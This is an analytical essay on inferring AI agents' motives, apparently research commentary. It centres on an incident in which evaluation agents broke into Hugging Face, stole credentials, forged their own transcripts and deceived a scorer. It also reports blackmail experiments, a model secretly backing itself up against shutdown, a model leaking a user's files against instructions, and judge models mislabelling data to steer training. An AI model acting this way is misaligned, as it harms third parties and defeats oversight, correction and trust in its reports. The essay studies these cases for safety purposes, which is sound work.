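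An agent looking for a solution would download the same evaluation records as an agent trying to understand the scorer. Wijk and colleagues favour the second explanation partly because many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, in which case there was no legitimate solution to steal. The agents expressed that confidence in their reasoning and messages, and an evaluator would have struggled to infer it from their commands.

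### How the investigators classified motives

Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, often running to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Wijk and colleagues therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge. It read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the peak hour for joining, around 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July, and tagged every reason it found for each agent:

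| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| The scorer's source code, information about the scorer, or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

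The judge also assigned each agent a main motive. For about 60% of agents, this was understanding the scorer or getting its source code, and for about 30%, it was finding solutions or records of other runs. Wijk and colleagues had no time to inspect these labels closely, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want another agent's record for the solution in it or for what it revealed about scoring. Confusing the two motives would change the 60% figure but not the combined total, so about nine in ten agents still seem to have been mainly seeking information.

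Many of them also sought access. Since 97 agents had the scorer tag and 66 had the tag for infrastructure or credentials, at least 63 had both. An evaluator who sorted each agent into either "information gathering" or "power seeking" would have to ignore one tag for most of the sample.

The most common tag also combines information with control. Some agents thought that Hugging Face might host part of the scorer, or that they could reach the scorer from there. The judge would have given the same tag to an agent that hoped to read the scorer's code and one that hoped to alter it. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to check the transcripts for what each agent planned to do with the scorer.

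Another limitation is that the 60% figure may not hold for all 700 attackers. Wijk and colleagues sampled every agent that joined in a single hour that morning, after agents had shown that they could read private data but before they could run commands on the servers. These agents joined an attack that was already popular, and their motives may differ from those of the agents that started it or took it further. A random sample of 100 attackers would have given an estimate for all 700, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

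Wijk and colleagues found that agents often joined the attack without a clear account of how it would help them, hoping to find something interesting to share. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that even the records of failed runs might contain "novel exploration". A judge that has to name a main motive for every agent will make vague hopes like this look more definite than they were.

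### Information, access and passing the test

The agents' stated reason for wanting credentials was to get into Hugging Face, learn about the scorer, and use what they learned to deceive it and pass the test. This behavior can be power seeking, information gathering, and cheating at once. An evaluator who asks only what the agents acquired will call it power seeking, one who asks why they wanted the access will call it information gathering, and one who also asks why they wanted the information will call it cheating.

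The chain doesn't excuse the agents. Carlsmith's definition of misaligned power seeking includes seeking access as a means to something else, so an agent that breaks into a company to read its files can still meet it. The information they wanted wasn't harmless either, since they meant to use it to deceive the scorer. But if they wanted the access only to pass the test, we would expect them to stop seeking it once it couldn't help them pass.

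OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the "collective", their name for the agents on the board. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". This behavior is closer to ordinary power seeking than the rest of the incident, because these agents were gathering general-purpose resources with no particular use in mind. They may still have expected the group to use those resources to cheat on the test, so access needn't have been a final goal.

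*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes a mistake, in which an AI system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which it knowingly violates the user's intent. Wijk and colleagues had judges check samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found strong evidence that the agents often knew they were violating the user's intent. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A few declined to take part, and one that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines decided not to, though it kept using stolen credentials.

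### Weighing the behavioural evidence

The agents' actions give some support to their stated reasons. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had ever solved, although these made up only 22% of the benchmark. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Agents that wanted access for its own sake would have had the same reason to join whatever their task. But the pattern could also arise because an agent that can solve its task submits an answer and stops running, which leaves it less time to find the board. OpenAI's finding that agents using more reasoning were more likely to join is consistent with this explanation.

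Many agents also gave up their own prospects to learn something. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't watch the scorer. Some agents left scripts that would report to the board when the scorer ran. These agents would never see the reports, and a faulty script could have made them fail. Others tried to crash their own target programs to see what would replace them. At least one agent tried to force its container to reset, and its transcript ends right after the attempt.

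An agent that wanted to keep its own access or influence would have had little reason to take these risks. But the agents that took them often believed they were already poisoned and had little to lose. Others were pressured, including one with a very large remaining budget that hesitated to end its run early for an experiment until other agents persuaded it that its chances were poor anyway. An agent could also sacrifice itself to make the group more powerful, so their risk-taking is stronger evidence against a desire for personal power than against a desire for collective power.

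One agent reasoned explicitly about the value of information. It had planned to leave behind a script that would report on the scorer and test a way of tampering with it. Shortly before submitting, it estimated that the tampering would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might have a more than 20% chance of spoiling its own result, so it deleted the script. An agent that wanted control over the scorer for its own sake would have been less likely to delete the script for these reasons.

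One of the board's main coordinators also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the access proved useless. It had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the target programs, which would let the agents replace those programs with easier ones, but the agents it sent to look found no connection. Its loss of interest suggests that it wanted the access only as a means, although the goal here was control of the targets as well as information. Its transcript stops soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget.

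The wider decline is harder to interpret. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all 11 that the judge had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think something external shut them down, and they attribute the fall in activity to both the shutdown and the lack of useful results. If 400 of 500 equally active agents stop, total activity falls by 80% even if the other 100 remain as active as before. Investigators could separate the two explanations by measuring activity only among agents that were running both before and after the shutdown.

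Some of the remaining agents stayed interested. When Hugging Face revoked their access on 13 July, one decided to wait for the service to recover. Another considered replacing an expired token for a different service, but it was asking whether the token could help with its current task, so even this isn't clear evidence that it wanted access for its own sake.

That same day, agents turned back to OpenAI's software store and obtained administrator credentials for it. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure how the agents used them, if at all. By 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. Wijk and colleagues' investigation covered events only up to 13 July, and the labels for a single hour on 11 July don't explain why agents took over the cluster a week later.

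The scorer the agents feared did not exist. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym checked only whether the flag was correct, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag they had calculated. An evaluator who knew this but saw only the agents' actions might have ruled out passing the test as a motive, because the agents spent days breaking into another company when they already had everything they needed to pass. A desire for access would have seemed the obvious explanation.

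As with the agent that wrongly thought payroll mattered to billing, the false belief explains the behaviour. The agents' actions also suggest that they held this belief. They warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flags, which would be pointless unless they thought seeing a flag could disqualify an agent. An evaluator could have seen these warnings on the message board without reading any agent's chain of thought.

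### Altered records and a judge that had taken part

Investigators who infer motives from transcripts need the transcripts to be accurate. The agents had been working on ways to falsify theirs. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or more than 7%, contain commands or results that an agent altered. In one test, an agent told the computer to print one word and the transcript showed another. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments, but they can't rule out subtler alterations. Their judge also missed some cases, including alterations by the agent that had founded the board.

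The agents altered the record of their actions but apparently not their chain of thought. A search of all the transcripts found no sign of agents planning to falsify their chain of thought to fool the scorer. In this case, an evaluator who distrusted the reasoning and used only the log would have relied on the part of the record that agents had learned to forge.

The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would see their actions but not their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest that it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. The agents' assumption makes their stated reasons more credible. They wrote out their plans to hide their cheating from the scorer, and would probably have been more careful if they had expected the scorer to see their reasoning.

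The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a bigger problem. It was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and described the change as a temporary diagnostic. The judge's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy of the model to review the case, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, since other agents on the board had approved the change.

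This bias could affect the motive labels directly, because a judge that adopts an agent's point of view will tend to accept the agent's stated aim as its real one. A finding that 60% of agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer may then show only that 60% wrote that they did. A charitable judge may also describe an attempt to control the scorer as an attempt to understand it. Wijk and colleagues also worry about bias in the other direction, because the judge may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

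They also acknowledge that the judge could have lied to protect the agents it was reading about. They saw no case of this but aren't confident they would have noticed one. They did find ordinary errors. One copy of the model overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

Human reviewers could check a random sample of the labels, as they did for SysAdmin, and a model from another developer could label the same transcripts. It would also help to have some judges label the transcripts with the agents' reasoning removed, using only the actions and messages. Comparing their labels with the originals would show how much the classification depends on what the agents wrote in their reasoning.

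### How well written reasoning reports motives

The agents' reasoning may not give their real reasons, even if the transcript is accurate and the judge is impartial. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. A common test is to add a hint to a question, check whether it changes the answer, and see whether the model mentions the hint in its reasoning. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Chen and colleagues used this method in 2025 and found that reasoning models rarely mention hints that influenced them.

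More recent results are more favourable to models' private reasoning, but not to the answers they give users. In *Lie to Me* (2026), three models acknowledged hints in 93–98% of their reasoning but in only 0–5% of their final answers. These rates are approximate because they come from a keyword search. They suggest that an evaluator could learn much more from reading an agent's reasoning than from asking it to explain itself afterwards.

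The measured rate of faithfulness also depends on the method used to judge it. In the same paper, one judge model rated the reasoning as faithful in 69.7% of cases, and another automated method gave 82.6%. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with someone, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. An evaluator who reports that agents stated a certain motive should therefore also report how the judge decided what counted as stating it.

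The models in *Lie to Me* were less open about social pressure than about breaking rules. This matters for the Hugging Face case because most agents joined when hundreds of others were joining. The judge found that 25 of the 100 agents had an assignment from another agent or a role in a division of labour, and that 21 wanted to help the others. If these agents also underreported the influence of their peers, those numbers are too low. An agent might have joined mainly because others had, but written about what it hoped to learn.

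OpenAI describes an agent that seems to have responded to this kind of pressure. It wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because this could harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. A label for the agent's main motive wouldn't show that the message changed what it was willing to do while its aims stayed the same.

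A stated reason can also have almost no effect on behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites experiments in which language models blackmailed people who planned to delete them. Some of the models wrote about self-preservation, but Macar and colleagues found that these sentences had a negligible effect on how often the models blackmailed people. In related experiments, Hopman and colleagues reduced Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18% by removing one instruction, which told the model to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

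The post therefore recommends using the chain of thought mainly to generate hypotheses, and testing them by changing the situation. The obvious experiment is to tell the Hugging Face agents that the scorer checks only the flag. If they really wanted to pass the test, they should submit the flag and stop. If they kept breaking into other systems, their concern about the scorer would look more like an excuse. Investigators can't run this experiment on the deactivated research model, but they could run it on GPT-5.6 Sol.

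OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model used the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. This suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on context rather than on a fixed desire for access. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, and neither change was designed to distinguish between motives.

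When nobody can rerun the agent, an evaluator can compare its stated aim with its choices. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly records which of two tasks models choose, and treats the reliability of their reports about their own motivation as an open question. An investigator could look at what each Hugging Face agent opened first after gaining access. An agent that says it wants to understand the scorer should start with evaluation files. If it starts by collecting more credentials, it should have some reason to think it needs them to reach those files.

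### What a model's activations can add

Investigators can also look for evidence in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact about the model from its activations. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) tested whether probes could predict if a model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written anything did as well as a judge that read all of its reasoning, and probes applied after the reasoning did better than the judge.

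This means the activations contained information about the model's use of hints that the judge didn't get from the text. It also suggests the model may already have been inclined to use the hint before it wrote any reasons. If the same were true of the Hugging Face agents, some might have been inclined to join the attack as soon as they read about it on the board, before they reasoned about the scorer.

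Activations have so far added little to the published accounts of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says it reviewed the agents' motives by studying their reasoning, actions and final outputs. It also used chain-of-thought monitoring to trace how the behaviour developed in training. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the research model, so they had no activations from it to examine.

Probes for motives would also be harder to build than probes for hints, because probes are trained on examples that are already correctly labeled. In a hint experiment, the researchers know whether the hint changed the model's answer, but nobody has a set of agents whose motives for breaking into a company are known for certain. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests making pairs of models that take the same bad action, one deliberately and the other by mistake, to see whether investigators can tell them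 apart. Researchers could also use these pairs to train and test a probe.

Even an accurate probe might not identify the motive behind an action. The post points out that one part of a model's internal processing may drive a behaviour while another part represents disapproval of it. A probe could therefore detect that an agent was thinking about the scorer, or knew that it was breaking the rules, even if that thought had no effect on what it did. To test whether it had an effect, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changed too.

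### METR's proposal for investigating motives

Shortly before its staff started work at OpenAI, METR proposed a standard way to investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log cases of agent misbehaviour and examine the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them closely. Investigators would mainly try to establish what "motives" drove the misbehaviour, and how training and the conditions of use produced them.

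METR divides an investigation into two parts. One is to establish what happened, including how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they tried to deceive people, whether they colluded and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The other is to look for the causes, such as particular training runs that rewarded the behaviour, and to assess whether the developer's planned remedies would address them. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

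Investigators would need to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or copies of the environments, staff interviews, and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. This would let them do much of what the Hugging Face investigation couldn't. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts and spoke with nine researchers, but they couldn't run the main model. Their agreement with OpenAI also kept them from investigating how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have gone further.

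OpenAI has since supplied part of the missing history in a technical report. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for unintended tools. One agent had to set the time on a social media post, but its interface had no way to do this. It explored the machine, found that its browser had full system privileges, and used them to take control and change the time. OpenAI writes that the model received a reward in cases like this, which can make the behaviour more common.

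Training of this kind could explain why the agents searched for credentials instead of reporting that their tasks were impossible. Their stated wish to pass the test explains why they wanted to know about the scorer, but it doesn't explain that search. They may have learned to look for extra access whenever they got stuck. If so, an agent could describe its aim truthfully and still leave out the habit that led it to pursue that aim by breaking in.

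METR suggests testing such explanations by removing particular parts of the training data and seeing how the resulting model behaves. If a model trained without rewards for unauthorised probing still tried to understand the scorer but no longer broke into other systems to do so, the habit would be the better explanation for the break-in.

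## Judging cases where the knowledge itself gives leverage

The Hugging Face agents broke into a company to look for information. An agent can also gain power from something its operator has told it to read. In that case, the log contains no search or theft, and the agent may not have known what it would find.

### Forecasts, passwords and secrets

Information gives leverage when knowing it lets the holder gain access to something or change what other people do. A password gives access to something closed. A secret that could ruin someone changes what that person will do, because the holder could expose it. A weather forecast gives no leverage because it only improves the holder's own choices, such as whether to take an umbrella.

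Tarsney's definition can count all three as gains in power, since each can widen what the agent could bring about. They differ in whether anyone could take the power away and leave the knowledge. A forecast gives the agent no hold over anyone, so there is nothing to take away. An administrator can change a password, after which the agent may remember the old one but can't use it. The power a secret gives is much harder to take away, because an agent that remembers the secret keeps its leverage for as long as the person concerned fears exposure, unless that person confesses first.

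A log also gives an evaluator less to go on when an agent reads a secret than when it reads a password. In the billing example, the agent reads the password in line 2 and uses it in line 3, so an evaluator can see two separate events. An agent that reads a secret has nothing further to collect or test, so the next event in the log may be the threat itself, which may look like a polite email.

The same information can help in different ways depending on who else has it. A forecast of a poor harvest helps a farmer decide what to plant. If only a grain trader has seen it, he can buy cheaply from farmers who would have refused to sell had they known.

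### Four hard cases

Much of what an agent finds at work could help it in more than one way:

| Information | Effect on the agent's own choices | Access it might open | Influence it might give |
|---|---|---|---|
| System map | Shows where a fault could be | Shows which machines lead to valuable ones | Very little |
| Staff directory | Shows whom to ask | Supplies usernames and details for impersonation | Shows whom to persuade or pressure |
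| Grader's source code | Shows what counts as success | May reveal flaws in the grading system | Helps the agent shape a score that people rely on |
| Advance notice of a shutdown | Lets the agent finish and hand over its work | None directly | Gives it time to lobby or threaten |

If every machine on a system map requires separate credentials, the map mostly helps an agent predict how the system will behave. But if the agent already holds an administrator password and doesn't know where it works, the map shows where to use it. An evaluator therefore can't classify the map without knowing what else the agent has.

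Knowing who might help can be more useful to an agent than a credential, even when that knowledge comes from something as harmless-looking as a staff directory. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, working as an office assistant, came to believe that the company had published a misleading safety result. The email system stopped it from writing to outsiders. In its reasoning, it then considered the colleagues it could still reach and noted that Jenny, a junior researcher, was "scared but possibly willing to act". It gave her evidence and drafted a question for her, and she posted it where researchers from other companies would see it.

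OpenAI's agents hoped to find the grader's source code at Hugging Face so that they could deceive the scorer. Knowing how work is graded can be harmless, since a student who reads a marking scheme may only learn what the examiner wants. The code gives an agent leverage if it lets the agent get a high score without doing the work, because people use the score to decide whether to release or retrain a model.

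Advance notice of a shutdown doesn't give an agent any new access. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, an operator told Gemini 3.1 Pro to close its open work and write a final post. The agent had instructions to comply gracefully with a shutdown, but its first response was, "First, I need to back myself up." It copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to make copies. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it removed the visible request and made a secret copy elsewhere. The agent hadn't sought the notice and already had every permission it used, but the notice gave it a reason and time to use them.

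### Blackmail from an inbox

In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which models gained leverage from reading their email. *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a summary of the work, describes how the researchers placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. Each model could read and send email, and had the mission of promoting American industrial competitiveness. Its inbox revealed three things:

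- The company was changing to a global strategy, which conflicted with the model's mission.
- The company was about to replace the model with an updated version.
- The executive in charge was hiding an extramarital affair.

The researchers also closed off milder responses, for example by telling the models that the other decision makers were unavailable and wouldn't change their minds anyway. They counted a response as blackmail only if Claude Sonnet 3.7 classified it as attempted blackmail and an automatic text search found the right email address and threatening words.

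All 16 models resorted to blackmail at least some of the time. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, and *Good Models, Bad Choices* between them give rates for six:

| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The company had given the models these emails to read, so reading them was authorised and within the task minimum. The models didn't need to search for damaging material or suspect that it existed. They had leverage over the executive as soon as they read about the affair, and the threat was the first action an evaluator could have called power seeking.

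An evaluator couldn't have inferred a model's motive from its reading, since a model that later attempted blackmail and one that didn't would both have opened the same emails. When the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. This suggests that the secret made blackmail possible, but the models attempted it because of the threats. Some models also wrote down this reason. Grok 3 Beta planned to use the affair "as leverage to pressure him into delaying the wipe", and called this risky and unethical.

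### How much the experiments prove

Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". An agent in a real company could usually object, ask someone else or look for a compromise. A rate of 96% is therefore very weak evidence of how often agents would blackmail people in ordinary use, and the researchers reported no real cases. A contrived situation was enough for their purpose, which was to find any situation in which safety training fails.

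The wording of the instructions also mattered. In related experiments by Hopman and colleagues, a single instruction accounted for most of Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail, so an evaluator would have been wrong to attribute all of it to a settled desire for self-preservation.

Some of the models may have been continuing a story. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Claude read the prompt as the opening of a drama and acted as AI characters in fiction tend to. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude. But as The Next Web (2026) argues, role-playing isn't much of an excuse. An executive who receives the email is under the same pressure whether or not the agent is role-playing.

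*Lessons from a Chimp (2025)* criticizes research on AI scheming more broadly, comparing it to earlier attempts to teach apes language. It argues that researchers should rely less on anecdotes, use proper control conditions and avoid unwarranted language about mental states. The blackmail experiments provide better evidence than anecdotes because they report rates and include runs without the threats to the model. But their scoring method detects threats in emails, so it supports the claim that a model sent a threat more strongly than the claim that the model wanted to survive.

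Recent models rarely misbehave in the published scenarios. According to The Next Web, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's evaluation. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tests a way of prompting models to reason about ethics, repeated two of the scenarios. In one, every model clearly refused to send confidential files to a competitor. In the other, which involved blackmail, most answers were either refusals or apparent refusals cut off by the length limit. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

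Part of the improvement may be specific to the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on invented situations resembling the evaluation. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Anthropic didn't train Opus 4.5 on those situations, and it also scored zero on the evaluation, which is better evidence of a general change. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this doesn't guarantee safety in all situations.

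New scenarios still produce similar behaviour. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, a user who wanted a fellow board member, Raj, to support a pay package asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for confidential material about him. The model found a personnel note about an undisclosed relationship, marked as off limits in governance discussions, and told her, "You walk into this coffee with immense leverage". It then drafted a veiled threat for her to send. This case is easier to judge than the 2025 experiments because the agent went looking for the note at the user's request, and the note prohibited this use. The leverage also went to the user. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, so the case shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

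### How knowledge helps or harms its holder in a game

Good's theorem shows that free information never has negative expected value for a lone decision maker. This is no longer true when other people respond to what the decision maker knows.

The economists Morton Kamien, Yair Tauman and Shmuel Zamir studied this problem in 1990, in games like this one. Ann and Ben bet on a hidden card, which is equally likely to be red or black. Ann announces a colour first, and then Ben does. If they name the same colour, each gets 2 points. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

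| What Ann knows | What Ben believes | Ann's average | Ben's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ann is guessing | 3 | 3 |
| The card's colour | Ann is guessing | 6 | 0 |
| The card's colour | Ann knows the colour | 2 | 2 |

If Ann is guessing, Ben does best to name the other colour, which gives each of them an even chance of 6 points. If Ann has secretly seen the card, she names the right colour, Ben still names the other one, and she always gets the 6 points. But if Ben knows she has seen the card, he copies her, and they get 2 points each. Lying wouldn't help Ann, because she would still get only 2 if Ben copied her and nothing if he didn't. So seeing the card raises Ann's expected score by 3 points if Ben doesn't know about it, and lowers it by 1 if he does.

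Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that public information can hurt everyone by destroying opportunities to share risk. Suppose two farmers know that hail will destroy one of their fields, but not which one. If both dislike risk, they will agree to split the surviving harvest. If a forecast reveals which field will be hit before they make the agreement, the farmer whose field is safe has no reason to share. Before the forecast, both would have preferred that nobody publish it.

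Ann's knowledge is worth most when Ben is unaware of it, whereas a blackmailer's knowledge is useless until the victim learns of it. The executive has reason to give in if:

increase in the chance of exposure if he refuses × harm from exposure > cost of giving in

If exposure would be five times as bad for him as keeping the model, he should give in only if refusing makes exposure more than 20 percentage points more likely. A threat has no effect if he thinks the agent can't or won't carry it out. If he finds out what the agent knows before it can act, he can cut off its email.

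An evaluator should therefore check who else knows what the agent has learned. If the agent conceals a discovery, it may be protecting an advantage like Ann's. If it mentions a secret to the person the secret is about, it may be threatening them or warning them that it has seen something it shouldn't have.

### When private information makes an agent act alone

An agent can keep a human from making a decision because of what it knows, even if it wants exactly what the human wants. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI assistant that can take an action immediately, shut itself off, or wait for the human to approve the action or switch it off. The assistant and the human receive the same payoff, so the assistant gains nothing from control itself.

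In their example, the human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

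Not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the assistant always waits, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average payoff rises to 7/4, the highest achievable.

A log of this policy would show the assistant sometimes bypassing its off switch. It does so because it knows something the human doesn't, though an evaluator might call this power seeking. When the assistant waits and asks for approval instead, the human can infer from the request that the code is modern.

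Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the human knows everything relevant that it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always defers if the human sees only the first digit, and the average payoff is 1. When the human sees the full number, the assistant does best by running one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. Letting the assistant send short messages can also make it defer less.

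When a human and an AI assistant share payoffs and both play optimally, better information never lowers their average payoff. But people may not consider what a request to approve code implies about that code. Garber and colleagues prove that a human who ignores this implication can do worse with more information. An assistant could then have a reason to keep the human less informed for the human's benefit, and an evaluator would find this hard to distinguish from concealment by an agent seeking control.

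The model covers a single decision and assumes that asking does not itself reduce the payoff, that the human is rational, and that the human and the agent share the same payoff. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Their results show that bypassing a human isn't enough to establish that an agent wants power, but not that operators should allow it. An operator can't easily check that an agent shares their goals, and the payoffs in the model may omit things people care about.

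### Judging motive, use or capacity

An evaluator can judge these cases by the agent's motive, by what the agent did with the knowledge, or by what the knowledge would allow it to do.

Motive matters most for predicting what the agent will do next and choosing a remedy. Lynch and colleagues point out that a model that fails to notice a harm needs different safeguards from one that notices and goes ahead. But motive is hard to establish when the agent gained its leverage through ordinary reading, and a good motive doesn't make an action acceptable. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 was helping a company founder with routine paperwork on his laptop when it found signs that he was misleading investors. In some runs, it sent information to a lawyer and warned the investors, although he had told it to stop. It may have been trying to protect the investors, but it used his private files to take an irreversible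 step, and it could have been wrong about the fraud. Lynch and colleagues think it should have refused to help any further.

Judging by use avoids punishing an agent for what it read. Kutasov and colleagues quote the reasoning of a model they had trained on examples of good advice about ethical dilemmas. The model had read about the affair, listed blackmail as its first option and rejected it as a betrayal of basic ethical principles. It had the same leverage as a model that sent the threat, and only judging by use would distinguish them.

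Evidence of use arrives late, and by then the victim may already have received the threat. Agents can also use knowledge through other people. In the simulation with Jenny, Lynch and colleagues counted only the runs in which a model itself sent confidential information outside the company, and found 9 in 260 runs across 13 models. Their count leaves out cases like Jenny's, where a person posts the message after the agent coaches them. They had no reliable automatic way to detect this coaching, in which each step can look reasonable on its own.

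Judging by capacity means asking what the agent could now do, regardless of what it intends. This is the only approach that can prevent harm before the agent acts, and it doesn't require a theory of the agent's mind. It fits least privilege, an old rule of computer security that gives each user or program only the access its job requires. Operators can apply the same rule to information.

Lynch and colleagues' tests of judge models provide some evidence that this works. They asked models to label 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". In one version, the prompt explained that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. In another, it left out that sentence:

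| Judge model | Wrong labels when told the consequence | Wrong labels when not told |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% |

Knowing what the label was for gave the judges a way to influence how future models behave, and they often used it. Withholding the one sentence that explained the label's purpose prevented most of the errors. The researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, and judges from other developers made far fewer errors when told what the label was for.

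The researchers also tried leaving the sentence in and defining the labels more strictly. Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell to 6.7%, but it gave no valid label in about three-quarters of cases, usually because it refused. Limiting what a judge can do with its knowledge can therefore work as well as withholding it, though some judges may stop doing the task.

An operator can also limit retention by erasing an agent's memory between tasks, so that a password or secret from one job isn't available in the next. But the agent then has to rediscover harmless facts too, and it may have saved copies elsewhere, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Erasure between tasks also wouldn't have prevented the blackmail in 2025, because the models learned about the affair and their replacement during the same task.

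Restricting what an agent can read makes it fail more often when it has to explore. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in any of ten files, two of which contain passwords. Blocking those two files will make the repair fail in 20% of runs. If an agent able to read them would misuse a password in one run in 1,000, blocking them is worthwhile only if a misuse does more than 200 times as much harm as a failed repair. That is probably true for a bank but may not be for a home computer.

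Some restrictions interfere much less with an agent's work because they provide the information without the access. On the billing server, the agent had good reason to find out whether the database password worked. The operator could provide a command that tests the password without revealing it or opening a session. The agent would learn just as much about the fault, and an evaluator would no longer have to work out why it wanted the login.

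Nobody can do the same for a secret in an inbox, because an assistant has to read an email before anyone knows what is in it. It seems fairer to judge the agent by how it uses a secret, and to limit what it can send. The operator could let it read everything but require a person to approve its outgoing messages. That would slow down routine correspondence, and the person might miss a veiled threat such as Gemini's draft to Raj, which would have looked to anyone else like a slightly tense note about teamwork.
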